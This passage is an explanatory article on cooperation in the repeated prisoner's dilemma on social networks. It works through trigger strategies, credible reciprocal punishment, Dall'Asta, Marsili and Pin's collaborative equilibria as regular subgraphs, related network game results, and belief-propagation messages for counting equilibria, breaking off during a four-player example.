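# Cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma on social networks: conditions found with statistical physics

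## What does repetition change when players are linked in a network?

The prisoner's dilemma is game theory's standard model of a situation where two people would both gain from cooperating, but each gains more if only the other cooperates. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it at the RAND Corporation in 1950. In the repeated version, the same two people play many rounds, and each can base their choices on what the other did in earlier rounds. This can make cooperation rational even for players who care only about their own payoffs.

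Most people have more than one partner, though, and their partners have partners of their own. In *Collaboration in Social Networks*, Dall'Asta, Marsili and Pin (2011) studied the repeated game on such networks and asked which players could keep cooperating out of self-interest. They used tools from statistical physics, the branch of physics that deals with very many interacting parts. The game itself can be understood without these tools, and is easiest to understand with two players first.

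### Two players

Both players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. A cooperator pays a cost X and gives the other player a benefit of 1. A defector pays nothing and gives nothing. The cost X lies between 0 and 1, so a mutual exchange leaves both players better off than no exchange at all. One player's payoffs are then:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1 − X | −X |
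| **Defect** | 1 | 0 |

In either column, defecting yields exactly X more than cooperating. Defection therefore dominates, meaning that it is the better choice whatever the other player does. For example, if X = 0.6, defecting against a cooperator yields 1 and cooperating yields 0.4. Against a defector, defecting yields 0 and cooperating yields −0.6. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, such that no player can gain by changing their own strategy alone. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium of a single round. It gives each player a payoff of 0, whereas mutual cooperation would give each 0.4.

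Repeating the game a fixed number of times does not make fully rational players cooperate. Suppose both players know that round 100 is the last. Both defect in that round because there is no later round to influence. Their choices in round 99 therefore cannot affect round 100, so they defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Wolitzky (2022) makes this argument in *Cooperation in Repeated Games, Communities, and Networks*, a lecture at MIT. Real players do not always behave this way. When Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play a hundred rounds, the two often cooperated. In theory, though, fully rational players can cooperate only if the game has no commonly known last round.

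The usual way to model such a game is with a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of the next round relative to this one. It can stand for patience. It can also stand for the chance that there will be another round: if δ = 0.9, the game lasts ten rounds on average. A player who earns π₀ in the first round, π₁ in the second and so on values the whole stream at

(1 − δ)(π₀ + δπ₁ + δ²π₂ + …).

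The factor (1 − δ) in front turns the total into a per-round average, so that 0.4 in every round is worth 0.4.

Now let both players use a trigger strategy: cooperate in the first round, keep cooperating as long as the other has always cooperated, and after any defection defect for ever. A player who sticks to this earns 1 − X in every round, worth 1 − X. A player who defects collects 1 immediately and 0 in every later round, worth 1 − δ. Cooperation is at least as good when

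1 − X ≥ 1 − δ, that is, when δ ≥ X.

At X = 0.6, cooperation is worth 0.4. Defection is worth 0.5 when δ = 0.5, so the arrangement fails, but only 0.2 when δ = 0.8, so it holds. The timing of the defection makes no difference, since a player who has cooperated for fifty rounds faces the same comparison in the fifty-first. Carrying out the threat is also rational, because against a partner who will now defect forever, cooperating would earn −X per round and defecting earns 0.

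### Why patience alone predicts little

Patient players can cooperate, but they won't necessarily do so, because permanent defection remains an equilibrium at every value of δ. When players are patient, many stranger arrangements are equilibria too. Wolitzky mentions one in which the players defect for seventeen rounds before cooperating. In another, they cooperate only every second round. With X = 0.5, that pattern requires δ of about 0.71 instead of 0.5, because the punishment comes two rounds after the offence and is therefore weighted by δ² rather than δ.

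The general result is called the "folk theorem" because game theorists knew it in the 1950s, before anyone had published it. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved a strong version for players who discount the future. If the players are patient enough, any combination of average payoffs that the game can produce can arise in an equilibrium of the repeated game, as long as each player gets more than the lowest payoff to which the others can hold them. This equilibrium is "subgame perfect", meaning that the strategies still form an equilibrium after any history of play, including one with defections. For three or more players, the proof needs an extra condition on the set of possible payoffs, so that the group can reward those who carry out a punishment.

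In the two-player dilemma, a player's floor is 0, because defecting in every round guarantees at least that much. This allows very lopsided arrangements. Let X = 0.6, and suppose the first player cooperates in every round while the second cooperates in only seven rounds out of ten. The first player averages 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 and the second averages 1 − 0.42 = 0.58. The first player is being exploited, but a sufficiently patient player will accept this rather than trigger permanent defection, because 0.1 is more than 0. The first player's gain vanishes only when the second player's share of cooperative rounds drops to six in ten.

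Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* that the theory of discounted repeated games predicts very little, because it typically cannot rule out any combination of actions. They tried a stricter test, under which a strategy must be optimal for all sufficiently high discount factors at once. When players observe one another's actions perfectly, the test rules out little, and a folk theorem still holds with a somewhat different minimum payoff. When each player instead receives a separate noisy signal of what the other did, and the noise is independent between players, only permanent defection passes the test in the prisoner's dilemma. How many equilibria remain thus depends heavily on what players can see. Dall'Asta and colleagues assume the favourable case, in which players see their neighbours' actions without error.

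The abundance of equilibria creates a further problem for groups. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, point out that standard results for very patient players reveal little about the kind of strategy a large group must use, such as whether to punish the offender or let cooperation collapse for everyone. On a network, this is the main question. Dall'Asta and colleagues therefore consider only a small family of trigger strategies, those whose threats a neighbour has reason to believe, and look for the equilibria that remain.

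### The local contribution game

In the network version each player occupies a node, and a link joins two players who interact. Everyone chooses once per round between cooperating and defecting, and the choice applies to all of a player's neighbours alike. A cooperator pays X once and gives every neighbour a benefit of 1. Writing sᵢ = 1 if player i cooperates and sᵢ = 0 if not, player i's payoff in one round is

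πᵢ = (number of i's neighbours who cooperate) − X·sᵢ.

In the local contribution game, a cooperator's contribution benefits only its neighbours. With two players and one link, the game reduces to the prisoner's dilemma above.

In a network of four players, Ann, Ben and Cleo are linked in a triangle, and Dan is linked only to Cleo. In the first round below, Ann and Cleo cooperate while Ben and Dan defect. All four cooperate in the remaining columns.

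| Player | Neighbours | Ann and Cleo cooperate, X = 0.6 | All cooperate, X = 0.6 | All cooperate, X = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Ben | 2 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Cleo | 3 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Dan | 1 | 1.0 | 0.4 | −0.5 |

Ben does best in the mixed round because he defects while two of his neighbours cooperate. Cleo could raise her payoff from 0.4 to 1 by defecting too, but Ann, Ben and Dan would then each lose 1. As before, defecting saves a player X whatever the neighbours do, so universal defection is the only equilibrium of a single round.

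The last column shows that a player's position in the network matters when the cost of cooperation is above 1. Cooperation at that cost is pointless between two people, but on a network it can still benefit a player who has enough cooperating neighbours. At X = 1.5, Ann, Ben and Cleo all gain from universal cooperation, but Dan does not. His one neighbour can never give him more than 1, so no threat will induce him to bear a cost of 1.5 round after round.

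The shape of the network matters because each player must take the same action towards all neighbours. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022), a survey of the theory, considers the case without this rule, in which each player plays a separate, identical prisoner's dilemma on every link, payoffs add up, and everybody sees everything. A player with five partners then gains five times as much by defecting on all of them as a player with one partner, and loses five times as much when they retaliate. These effects cancel, so the condition for cooperation is the same as for a single pair, whatever the network's shape. In the local contribution game, however, defection saves X regardless of how many neighbours a player has, while the loss grows with the number of neighbours who respond.

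The same rule makes punishment hard to target. If Cleo stops cooperating to punish Ben, she also withdraws her benefit from Ann and Dan, who may have done nothing wrong. If they stop cooperating in response, she loses the benefit she was getting from them.

### Two ways of charging for cooperation

Dall'Asta and colleagues define the cost of cooperation in two ways. In the first, it is the same fixed X for every player who cooperates. This suits a contribution that takes the same effort however many people benefit, such as clearing a shared path. In the second, the cost is proportional to the player's number of neighbours, k, so X = xk, where x is the cost per neighbour. This is closer to help that takes time with each recipient.

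In the four-player example with x = 0.6, Dan's cost is 0.6, Ann's and Ben's are 1.2 each, and Cleo's is 1.8. If all cooperate, each earns 0.4 per neighbour. No one now has too few neighbours to gain from mutual cooperation, as Dan did at a fixed cost of 1.5, but Cleo can no longer benefit from spreading one fixed cost over three neighbours. She still cannot cooperate with Ann while defecting against Ben, so the proportional cost does not restore the separate games in Wolitzky's argument.

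A cost per neighbour and a fixed total cost are equivalent when every player has the same number of neighbours. With four neighbours, for example, a cost of 0.6 per neighbour is a fixed cost of 2.4. The two conventions differ when some players have many more links than others. In *Population Structure Induces a Symmetry Breaking Favoring the Emergence of Cooperation*, Pacheco, Pinheiro and Santos (2009) simulated players who copy successful neighbours. They compared cooperators who pay a given amount in each game with cooperators who spread one fixed amount over all their games. Switching to the fixed amount made no difference to cooperation on networks where everyone had equally many links, but raised it sharply on very unequal networks. Their fixed cost is not quite the same as the fixed X used here, because spreading it over more games also reduces what each neighbour receives, whereas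 every neighbour in the local contribution game receives the full 1.

### Kinds of network

A player's degree is their number of neighbours. A loop is a route along links that returns to its starting point without using any link or intermediate player twice, like the triangle of Ann, Ben and Cleo. A tree is a connected network without loops. Removing the link between Ann and Ben would turn the example into a tree.

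Results about one particular network of four people, or of four thousand, do not travel far. Dall'Asta and colleagues therefore mostly study random graphs, networks drawn by chance according to a stated rule, because for a large population almost every draw has nearly the same overall properties. Three rules recur in their work:

- In a **random regular graph** every player has the same degree K, and chance decides only who is linked to whom.
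- In an **Erdős–Rényi graph** every pair of players has the same probability of a link, independently of all other pairs. Degrees then vary, but in a large sparse network few players stray far from the average.
- In a **scale-free graph** the share of players with degree k falls off as a power of k, so most players have few links and a handful of "hubs" have very many. In one of the networks that Dall'Asta and colleagues examine, the share is proportional to k^−2.5 for degrees from 2 to 70. A player with two neighbours is then about 7,000 times as common as one with seventy.

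When such graphs are large and the average degree stays small, short loops are rare, so the surroundings of a typical player look like a tree. This structure makes the counting feasible with belief propagation, a method that is exact on trees. Real social networks have more short loops, because two friends of the same person are often friends with each other.

For a given network and a given cost, which sets of players can keep cooperating round after round, and how many such sets are there? In the four-player network, each person either cooperates or defects, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible sets of cooperators, including the empty set. A network of 40 players, the size Dall'Asta and colleagues draw as an illustration, has about 1.1 trillion. Most of these sets would break up at once because some member would do better by defecting.

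## Which threats of punishment are credible?

A set of cooperators can last only if each member expects to lose more by defecting than it saves. This expectation depends on threats of punishment, and a threat deters nobody if the player who makes it would lose by carrying it out. This problem does not arise with only two players, but on a network the punisher usually has other neighbours whose cooperation may be worth keeping.

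### Three players in a triangle

Dall'Asta and colleagues start from three players who are all linked to each other. Ann, Ben and Cleo form a triangle like this once Dan leaves the network. Let X = 0.6, and suppose Ann and Ben announce that they will cooperate only as long as everybody does. If Cleo cooperates too, each player earns 2 − 0.6 = 1.4 per round. If she defects and the other two stop cooperating in response, all three earn 0 from then on.

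But Ann and Ben can instead ignore Cleo's defection and go on cooperating with each other, which earns each of them 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Dall'Asta and colleagues conclude that Cleo should not believe the threat. She defects and earns 2 in every round while Ann and Ben cooperate.

If the cost rises to 1.5, each player earns only 0.5 when all three cooperate, but the threat to stop cooperating is credible. If Cleo defects, Ann would earn 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 by continuing to cooperate with Ben alone. She does better to stop, and so does Ben. Cleo can foresee this, so she cooperates if she is patient. The higher cost makes cooperation among all three possible because any two of them would lose by cooperating without the third.

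Some cooperation also survives at X = 0.6. Ann and Ben can each make their cooperation depend only on the other. One cooperating partner is enough to make cooperation worthwhile for each of them, and each would stop if the other defected. Cleo then defects for ever and benefits from both without being punished. Dall'Asta and colleagues call such punishment player-specific, meaning that a cooperator watches some neighbours and deliberately ignores the rest.

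Their objection to the threat against Cleo rests on a stricter test than subgame perfection, the usual test of credibility in repeated games. If Ann is certain that Ben will stop cooperating after Cleo defects, she should stop too, since cooperating alone would earn her −0.6. Permanent defection by all three is an equilibrium, so the threat is subgame perfect. It fails only if Ann assumes that Ben will keep cooperating as long as she does. That assumption is reasonable, since both would gain from cooperating, but subgame perfection doesn't require it.

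Another arrangement in the triangle fails even the usual test. Keep X = 0.6, and let Ann watch Ben, Ben watch Cleo, and Cleo watch Ann. Each player has one watcher, which was enough to deter defection between two players. Suppose Cleo defects. Ben is supposed to stop cooperating, but Ann is watching him and would then stop too. Punishing Cleo would earn Ben 1 in the round when he stops and 0 in every later round, which is worth 1 − δ. Overlooking her defection earns him 0.4 in every round, because Ann isn't watching Cleo and keeps cooperating. When δ is above 0.6, Ben therefore overlooks the defection, and Cleo goes unpunished.

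Ben's threat to punish Cleo is not credible because she is not the one who would punish him for defecting. If she were, her defection would remove his reason to cooperate, and he would gain by defecting too. Punishment therefore has to be reciprocal, meaning that players punish only those who would punish them.

### The general condition

The same reasoning applies on any network. Take one cooperator with c cooperating neighbours. Of these, γ are her punishers, who will stop cooperating for ever if she defects. She also watches certain neighbours herself, and will stop for ever if one of them defects. Proposition 1 of Dall'Asta and colleagues concerns players who consider only the direct effects of a defection. If such players are patient enough, an arrangement is a Nash equilibrium when every cooperator satisfies

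X ≤ γ < X + 1

and her punishers are exactly the players whom she punishes. Dall'Asta and colleagues call this a collaborative equilibrium. Since γ is a whole number, the inequalities leave only one possibility, which is X rounded up: one punisher at a cost of 0.6, two at 1.5, three at 2.4.

The proof compares what a cooperator earns per round in the long run under different choices. In the first case, everyone else cooperates. If she cooperates too, she earns c − X. If she defects, she saves X but loses the contributions of her γ punishers, so she earns c − γ. She has no reason to defect if γ ≥ X.

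Now suppose a neighbour who is not one of her punishers defects. She loses that neighbour's contribution whatever she does, but all γ of her punishers will still punish her if she stops cooperating. Continuing to cooperate earns her c − 1 − X, and stopping earns her c − 1 − γ. Since γ ≥ X, she should continue, so a threat to punish this neighbour would not be credible. Players therefore punish only their own punishers, which means that punishment must be mutual. If Ben punishes Ann, Ann also punishes Ben.

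When one of her punishers defects, only γ − 1 remain. Continuing still earns c − 1 − X, but stopping now earns c − 1 − (γ − 1). Stopping is better if γ − 1 < X, which is the right-hand inequality. A cooperator must therefore have just enough punishers to make her cooperate, so that she would stop if any one of them defected. If she had more, she would keep cooperating after a single defection, and her partners would know that her threat to punish it was not credible.

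Dall'Asta and colleagues require only that the discount factor be "sufficiently large". The exact threshold follows from their payoffs. A player who defects earns c in the first round and c − γ in every later one, which is worth

(1 − δ)c + δ(c − γ) = c − δγ.

Cooperation is worth c − X. It is at least as good when δγ ≥ X, that is, when

δ ≥ X/γ.

With one punisher, this is the two-player condition δ ≥ X. For any number of punishers, the condition does not depend on the number of cooperating neighbours, c, because neighbours who would not punish a defection contribute the same amount whether or not the player defects. A player with fifty cooperating neighbours therefore needs as much patience as a player with two, if both have two punishers.

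In the triangle at X = 1.5, the threshold is 1.5/2 = 0.75. Cooperation is worth 0.5 to each player. Defection earns 2 once and nothing afterwards, which is worth 2(1 − δ). At δ = 0.7 that comes to 0.6, and cooperation fails. At δ = 0.8 it comes to 0.4, and cooperation holds. Other costs give these thresholds:

| Cost X | Punishers γ | Lowest δ that supports cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |
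| 0.9 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 1.1 | 2 | 0.55 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 1.9 | 2 | 0.95 |
| 2.1 | 3 | 0.70 |

The required patience climbs towards 1 as the cost X approaches a whole number, then drops once X passes it, because each cooperator then has one more punisher. For example, cooperation takes less patience at a cost of 1.1 than at 0.9, if each cooperator can have a second punisher in the network.

Discounting also alters the other half of the condition. By the same arithmetic, a player who has lost one of her punishers gains by stopping when X > δ(γ − 1). For a player with discount factor δ, the full requirement is therefore

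δ(γ − 1) < X ≤ δγ.

When δ is close to 1, this gives X rounded up. Less patient players need more punishers. At X = 0.9 and δ = 0.6, two players cannot cooperate, since 0.6 is less than 0.9. Three players in a triangle can, if each watches both others. Cooperation is then worth 1.1 to each, against 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 for defection. If Cleo defects, Ann would earn 0.1 per round by carrying on with Ben, while stopping is worth 0.4, so she would stop. More patient players are more willing to cooperate but less willing to punish. At X = 0.9, very patient players would forgive Cleo, so their threat to stop would not be credible.

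### From threats to subgraphs

When punishment is reciprocal, two linked players either both threaten to punish each other or neither does. An equilibrium can therefore be represented by a subgraph of the network, made up of the cooperators and the links along which they threaten each other. Each cooperator must have exactly γ of these links. Dall'Asta and colleagues show that every collaborative equilibrium gives such a subgraph, and that every such subgraph supports an equilibrium in which its players cooperate and all others defect.

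The cost determines the shape of the subgraph:

- For X up to 1, every cooperator has one marked link, so the cooperators form separate pairs, which physicists call dimers.
- For X above 1 and up to 2, every cooperator has two marked links. Following them from player to player must eventually lead back to the start, so the cooperators form separate loops.
- For higher costs, the cooperators form γ-regular subgraphs with γ of 3 or more, webs in which every member depends on at least three others.

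At X = 0.6, this leaves six equilibria among the sixteen possible sets of cooperators. Four are the linked pairs: Ann and Ben, Ann and Cleo, Ben and Cleo, and Cleo and Dan. In the fifth, all four players cooperate, which is possible because the pairs Ann–Ben and Cleo–Dan have no member in common and can cooperate at the same time. In the sixth, everyone defects. At X = 1.5, either the triangle of Ann, Ben and Cleo cooperates or everyone defects. Above X = 2 nobody cooperates, because Ann and Ben have only two neighbours each and Dan has one.

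When all four cooperate at X = 0.6, Ann, Ben and Dan all benefit from Cleo's contribution, but only Dan would react if she stopped. Two neighbours can therefore both cooperate even though neither would react if the other stopped. Different threats may also sustain the same group of cooperators. For example, four players in a ring can pair up in two ways, which count as two equilibria because they differ in who would react to whom.

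If the cost of cooperating is proportional to the number of neighbours, players need different numbers of punishers. At x = 0.6 per neighbour, Ann, Ben and Cleo need two punishers each, and Dan needs one. Only Cleo can punish Dan, but she would keep cooperating if he defected, because Ann and Ben are the two punishers she needs. So only Ann, Ben and Cleo can cooperate, and Dan benefits without cooperating. Cleo's cost is 1.8, so she earns 2 − 1.8 = 0.2 per round and keeps cooperating only if δ is at least 1.8/2 = 0.9. All four players would gain from universal cooperation, but no collaborative equilibrium among very patient players includes Dan.

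Trees are even more restrictive, because any selection of links from a finite tree leaves some player with only one marked link. If everyone has the same cost and it is above 1, nobody on a tree can cooperate. Cooperation can be possible when costs vary between players. On a line of three with a cost of 0.6 per neighbour, the player in the middle needs two punishers and the players at the ends need one each, so all three can cooperate.

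The translation turns a question about infinitely many strategies into a question about the shape of a network. Belief propagation can then count the solutions.

### Players who look further ahead

Proposition 1 depends on players being "nearsighted", meaning that they consider which neighbours will respond directly to a defection but ignore the further defections those responses may set off. A chain of defections can return to a player by another route only if the network has loops. Dall'Asta and colleagues describe nearsightedness as a lack of common knowledge. Players know only their neighbours and how many partners each neighbour has.

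The assumption does not affect the decision to cooperate, because a defector loses at least γ contributions and any further losses from a chain of reactions only make defecting worse. However, foresight can make a player either more or less willing to punish.

Foresight can make a threat credible that a nearsighted player would never carry out. Suppose Ann and Ben cooperate as a pair at X = 0.6, and Ann knows that Ben would also punish Cleo. If Cleo defects, Ann can foresee that Ben is about to stop cooperating, so she should stop too, even though her cooperation did not depend on a threat from Cleo. Foresighted players can therefore sustain some arrangements without reciprocity, including full cooperation in the triangle. Collaborative equilibria are only some of the arrangements that rational players could agree on.

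Foresight can also destroy a collaborative equilibrium. Dall'Asta and colleagues give a five-player counterexample in their supporting information. Players 1, 2 and 3 need two punishers each, and players 4 and 5 need one each. Removing player 1 separates players 2 and 4 from players 3 and 5. The mutual threats must then form a chain in the order 4–2–1–3–5.

To see what goes wrong, suppose player 1 is also linked to players 4 and 5, with no threats on those links, so the network is two triangles that meet at player 1. Let players 1, 2 and 3 each have a cooperation cost of 1.5. When all five cooperate, player 1 earns 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 per round. Now player 2 defects, and player 4 sees this and defects too. If player 1 keeps cooperating, so do players 3 and 5, and player 1 earns 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 per round. If player 1 instead stops cooperating to punish player 2, player 3 stops in response, then player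 5 stops, and player 1 ends up with 0.

A foresighted player 1 therefore does not punish player 2. Player 2 knows this, so it defects and earns 1 per round from player 1's contribution, instead of the 0.5 it would earn by cooperating. A nearsighted player 1 would punish player 2, because it foresees only player 3's response and expects to lose 1 and save 1.5 by punishing.

The weak point is that player 1 is the only link between the two halves. When player 2 defects, cooperation collapses in one half, but player 1 can still protect the other by continuing to cooperate. If the threats had offered a route around player 1, the defection would have reached players 3 and 5 anyway, and player 1 would have had no reason to keep cooperating. Dall'Asta and colleagues therefore require that removing a cooperator leave the rest of its connected group of mutual threats connected.

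Pairs and loops always meet this condition, because removing one member leaves a single player or a connected chain. Complete graphs, in which everyone is linked to everyone else, meet it too. Trees are safe for a different reason. They contain no extra links like those from player 1 to players 4 and 5, so the chain of defections cannot take away anything that a nearsighted player overlooks. Dall'Asta and colleagues expect the condition to hold on most random and dense graphs, though they do not prove it. They consider scale-free networks with proportional costs the most doubtful case, since removing a hub could break a group apart. They therefore treat their counts of equilibria as upper bounds.

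For costs up to 2, the subgraphs are pairs and loops, and nearsightedness is harmless if all players need the same number of punishers. The upper bound matters when costs are higher or when players in a network need very different numbers of punishers.

### When news travels

Nearsighted players react only to what they see their neighbours do. *The Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in a Network* (Kinateder, 2010) studies players who also observe only their neighbours but tell one another what they have seen, so they can learn of defections further away. News travels one link per round.

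In his game, unlike the local contribution game, each player's payoff depends on what everyone does. Each player earns 3 if all cooperate and 1 if all defect. A lone defector earns 4, but if two or more defect while others cooperate, each defector earns 2. Anyone who cooperates while somebody else defects earns 0. These payoffs make punishment credible without any restriction on who punishes whom, because after a defection anywhere, every cooperator earns 0 and would earn more by defecting.

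Delay then affects only the patience that cooperation requires. If everyone sees everyone, a defector earns 4 once and 1 from then on. Cooperation holds when 3 ≥ 4(1 − δ) + δ, so δ must be at least 1/3. On a line of three players, someone at one end can defect without the player at the other end hearing of it at once. The defector earns 4, then 2 while only the middle player has responded, and then 1. Cooperation now requires

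2δ + δ² ≥ 1,

which means a δ of about 0.414 or more. The diameter d of a network is the number of links between the two players who are furthest apart. In general, 2δ + δᵈ ≥ 1 is enough for the trigger strategies to hold.

For a diameter of 3 the threshold is about 0.453. It never exceeds 0.5, however large the network, because the defector's own neighbours respond in the next round and reduce the defector's payoff to 2, already below the payoff from cooperation. Delay therefore raises the patience required in Kinateder's game, but only to a limited extent. Players in his model can also lie about what they have seen. Every equilibrium with truthful reports remains an equilibrium when lying is possible, and there are also new ones, including some in which a player lies.

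In an earlier paper about truthful reports, Kinateder found that the level of cooperation depends on the network's diameter and not on its clustering coefficient, which measures how often a player's neighbours are linked to each other. Research on gossip has found the opposite. In *Clustering drives cooperation on reputation networks, all else fixed*, David-Barrett (2023) simulated groups of ten players with four links each. There are 59 different connected networks of this kind, with clustering from 0 to 70 per cent.

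Each simulation had one cheat and nine cooperators. The cooperators refused to cooperate with anyone who had cheated them, or whom enough of their trusted friends considered a cheat. Cooperators needed fewer meetings to start doing better than the cheat when clustering was higher. When clustering was above 30 per cent, they needed less than one meeting per player on average, so they were doing better before the cheat had met all four partners.

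The two models give different results because news spreads differently in them. In Kinateder's model, players relay reports about strangers along any path, and only the path's length matters. In David-Barrett's simulations, two people gossip about a third whom they both know, which requires a triangle. Each of his players is permanently a cheat or a cooperator, so the simulations measure how quickly cheats lose out, but not whether cooperating is any player's best choice. His players also respond to each partner separately, so unlike players in the local contribution game, they can refuse to help a cheat without harming cooperation with their other partners.

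To punish a particular player, the others must also know who defected. *Repeated Games and Networks* (Nava 2015), a survey, describes a result by Marie Laclau for players who observe only their own payoffs but can send messages to everyone. In this setting, a folk theorem holds for all payoff functions only if no two players have the same neighbours, not counting each other. Ann and Ben violate this condition because Cleo is the only other neighbour each of them has. If one of them defects and Cleo's payoff drops by 1, each can blame the other.

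Nava reports that Renault and Tomala proved another such result in 1998, for infinitely patient players who observe their neighbours' actions but have no separate channel for messages. Their folk theorem holds exactly when the network stays connected after any one player is removed. This condition resembles the one that excludes Dall'Asta and colleagues' counterexample, but it concerns the flow of information and applies to the whole network rather than to the group of mutual threats.

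### Punishments that end

The model in *Efficiency in Repeated Two-Action Games with Local Monitoring* (Nava and Piccione, 2011) is the closest of these to the local contribution game. Its players know who their own neighbours are but not how the rest of the network looks. Each takes the same action towards all neighbours, and payoffs add up over links. The local contribution game with a cost proportional to the number of neighbours is a special case. Nava and Piccione proved that sufficiently patient players can all cooperate in every round, whatever the network is, for almost any beliefs they hold about it. In the prisoner's dilemma with equal payoffs and equal patience, this is true for all beliefs, even if everyone knows the whole network.

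In the four-player example at x = 0.6, however, the only collaborative equilibrium with any cooperation left Dan out, because the punishment there lasts for ever. Suppose all four cooperate and everyone watches all their neighbours. If Dan defects, Cleo can keep cooperating and earn 2 − 1.8 = 0.2 per round from Ann and Ben, or she can stop and earn 2 once, then 0 after Ann and Ben respond. Stopping gives her a discounted average of 2(1 − δ) per round, which is better only if δ is below 0.9. None of the four wants to defect first if δ is at least 0.6. Full cooperation therefore works for δ between 0.6 and 0.9 and fails above that, because a more patient Cleo would lose too much by punishing Dan.

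According to Nava, a central difficulty in the field is that permanent punishment can be so severe that players who have seen a defection prefer to keep cooperating. Glenn Ellison solved this in 1994 for players who meet at random, by making punishment milder. One of his methods uses a random draw that everyone can observe. Suppose that δ = 0.99 in the four-player example, and that after each round a public draw cancels all punishment with probability 0.2. Players then give the next round of an ongoing punishment a weight of only 0.99 × 0.8 ≈ 0.79. This is between 0.6 and 0.9, so Cleo is willing to punish Dan, nobody wants to defect first, and all four players can cooperate.

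Cooperation also returns after a mistake, since every punishment eventually ends. Nava reports that Cho (2011) used public draws to obtain equilibria of this kind on every network. Without a public signal, cooperation is harder to restore. If Cleo's neighbours disagree about when her punishment of Dan should end, she cannot satisfy them all, because she must take the same action towards everyone. The disagreement can lead to an endless series of new punishments.

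Nava and Piccione do not use the public draw. In one of their constructions, for infinitely patient players, each pair keeps a tally of the defections that each player still owes the other, and a player defects whenever any neighbour's tally requires it. On a ring of six, a single defection spreads in both directions until the two waves reach the opposite player at the same moment and die out. If somebody fails to respond, a defection may circulate in one direction until a matching defection in the other direction cancels it. This construction requires δ = 1 because the tallies can grow without limit. On a large star, for example, a player at the edge might defect for a thousand rounds while everyone else cooperates. The hub would then have to answer all of those defections, which would disrupt its cooperation with everybody else.

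For δ below 1, Nava and Piccione therefore cap the tallies. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player answers an unexpected defection with two rounds of defection, while the offender cooperates. On networks without loops, this restores full cooperation after any series of mistakes if δ is close enough to 1. Their proof relies on players attributing an unexpected defection to the neighbour who committed it, not to a disturbance further away, and expecting that neighbour's next move to depend only on the dealings between the two of them. These beliefs have much the same effect as nearsightedness in Dall'Asta and colleagues' model, in that players don't expect trouble to reach them from elsewhere in the network.

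## How does belief propagation count cooperative equilibria?

Checking every possible arrangement of threats is impractical on all but the smallest networks. If 40 players have four neighbours each, the network has 80 links, and any subset of those links might be the set of mutual threats, which gives 2⁸⁰ (about 10²⁴) possibilities. Belief propagation instead adjusts 160 probabilities, two for each link, until they are consistent with one another.

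Belief propagation has several origins, according to *Spin Glass Concepts in Computer Science, Statistics, and Learning* (Montanari, 2026). Physicists used equations of this kind in the 1930s to study magnetism on trees. Gallager introduced the algorithm for decoding in the 1960s, and researchers on probabilistic inference rediscovered it in the 1980s. Physicists meanwhile developed the "cavity method", which removes one part of a system and works out how the rest behaves without it. The fields became aware of how closely their work was connected only between 2000 and 2005.

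### A yes or no on every link

The first step is to describe an equilibrium by its links. Pretti and Weigt, in *Sudden emergence of q-regular subgraphs in random graphs*, give every link a variable that is either 1 or 0. For collaborative equilibria, the variable is 1, and the link is active, if the two players condition their cooperation on each other, and 0 otherwise. The constraint on each player is that she either has exactly γ active links and cooperates, or has none and defects.

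The four-player network of Ann, Ben, Cleo and Dan has four links and therefore 16 selections. At a cost of 0.6, where γ is 1, the selections that satisfy everybody's constraint are the six equilibria listed earlier. Activating both Ann–Cleo and Cleo–Dan, for example, fails because it gives Cleo one punisher too many.

Each constraint involves only one player's links, but two players share each link. Whether Cleo can use her link to Ben depends on Ben's other links, which depend on his other neighbours' links, and so on through the network. Belief propagation summarises everything beyond a link in a single probability.

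### The message from one player to another

This probability is called a message. Suppose we remove the link between i and j and pick at random one of the arrangements still possible on i's side. The message from i to j, written μ(i→j), is the probability that i cooperates in that arrangement but is one punisher short, so that she needs j.

Removing the link avoids counting j's influence twice. Newman (2022), in *Message passing methods on complex networks*, explains this with the simpler problem of whether a node belongs to the largest connected part of a network. A node belongs to it if any of its neighbours does. But a neighbour may be connected to that part only through the node itself, in which case it can't be what connects the node. Removing the node before examining its neighbours rules out such cases. Likewise, i's message to j must depend only on i's other neighbours.

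Let Q(n) be the probability that exactly n of those other neighbours need i as a punisher. Three situations are consistent with the constraint on i:

- **i defects.** None of her other neighbours needs her, and she does not use the link to j. This has weight Q(0).
- **i needs j.** Exactly γ − 1 other neighbours need her, so she must have j as well. This has weight Q(γ − 1).
- **i already has enough punishers.** Exactly γ other neighbours need her, and the link to j stays inactive. This has weight Q(γ).

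The message is the share of the second situation in the total:

μ(i→j) = Q(γ − 1) / [Q(0) + Q(γ − 1) + Q(γ)].

Suppose that γ = 2 and that i has three neighbours besides j, whose messages to her are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. The probability that none of them needs her is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.24. The three ways in which exactly one can need her have a total probability of 0.24 + 0.16 + 0.06 = 0.46. For exactly two, the total is 0.16 + 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.26. The probability that all three need her is 0.04, but the calculation discards this case because a cooperator with three punishers would violate the constraint. The message to j is therefore 0.46/0.96, or about 0.48.

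Multiplying these probabilities assumes that the three neighbours are independent once i is removed. This is true on a tree, because i was the only connection between them. If costs differ between players, each player's own γ replaces the common one, and the rest of the equation stays the same.

### A line of four players

If we remove the link between Ann and Cleo, the four-player network becomes the line Ann–Ben–Cleo–Dan. At a cost of 0.6, this line has five equilibria. In one, nobody cooperates. In three others, only one pair cooperates (Ann–Ben, Ben–Cleo, or Cleo–Dan). In the fifth, both Ann–Ben and Cleo–Dan cooperate. The messages should reproduce this count.

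Ann has no neighbour except Ben. With the link to him removed, Q(0) = 1 and Q(1) = 0. Since γ − 1 = 0, the message from Ann to Ben is

1 / (1 + 1 + 0) = 1/2.

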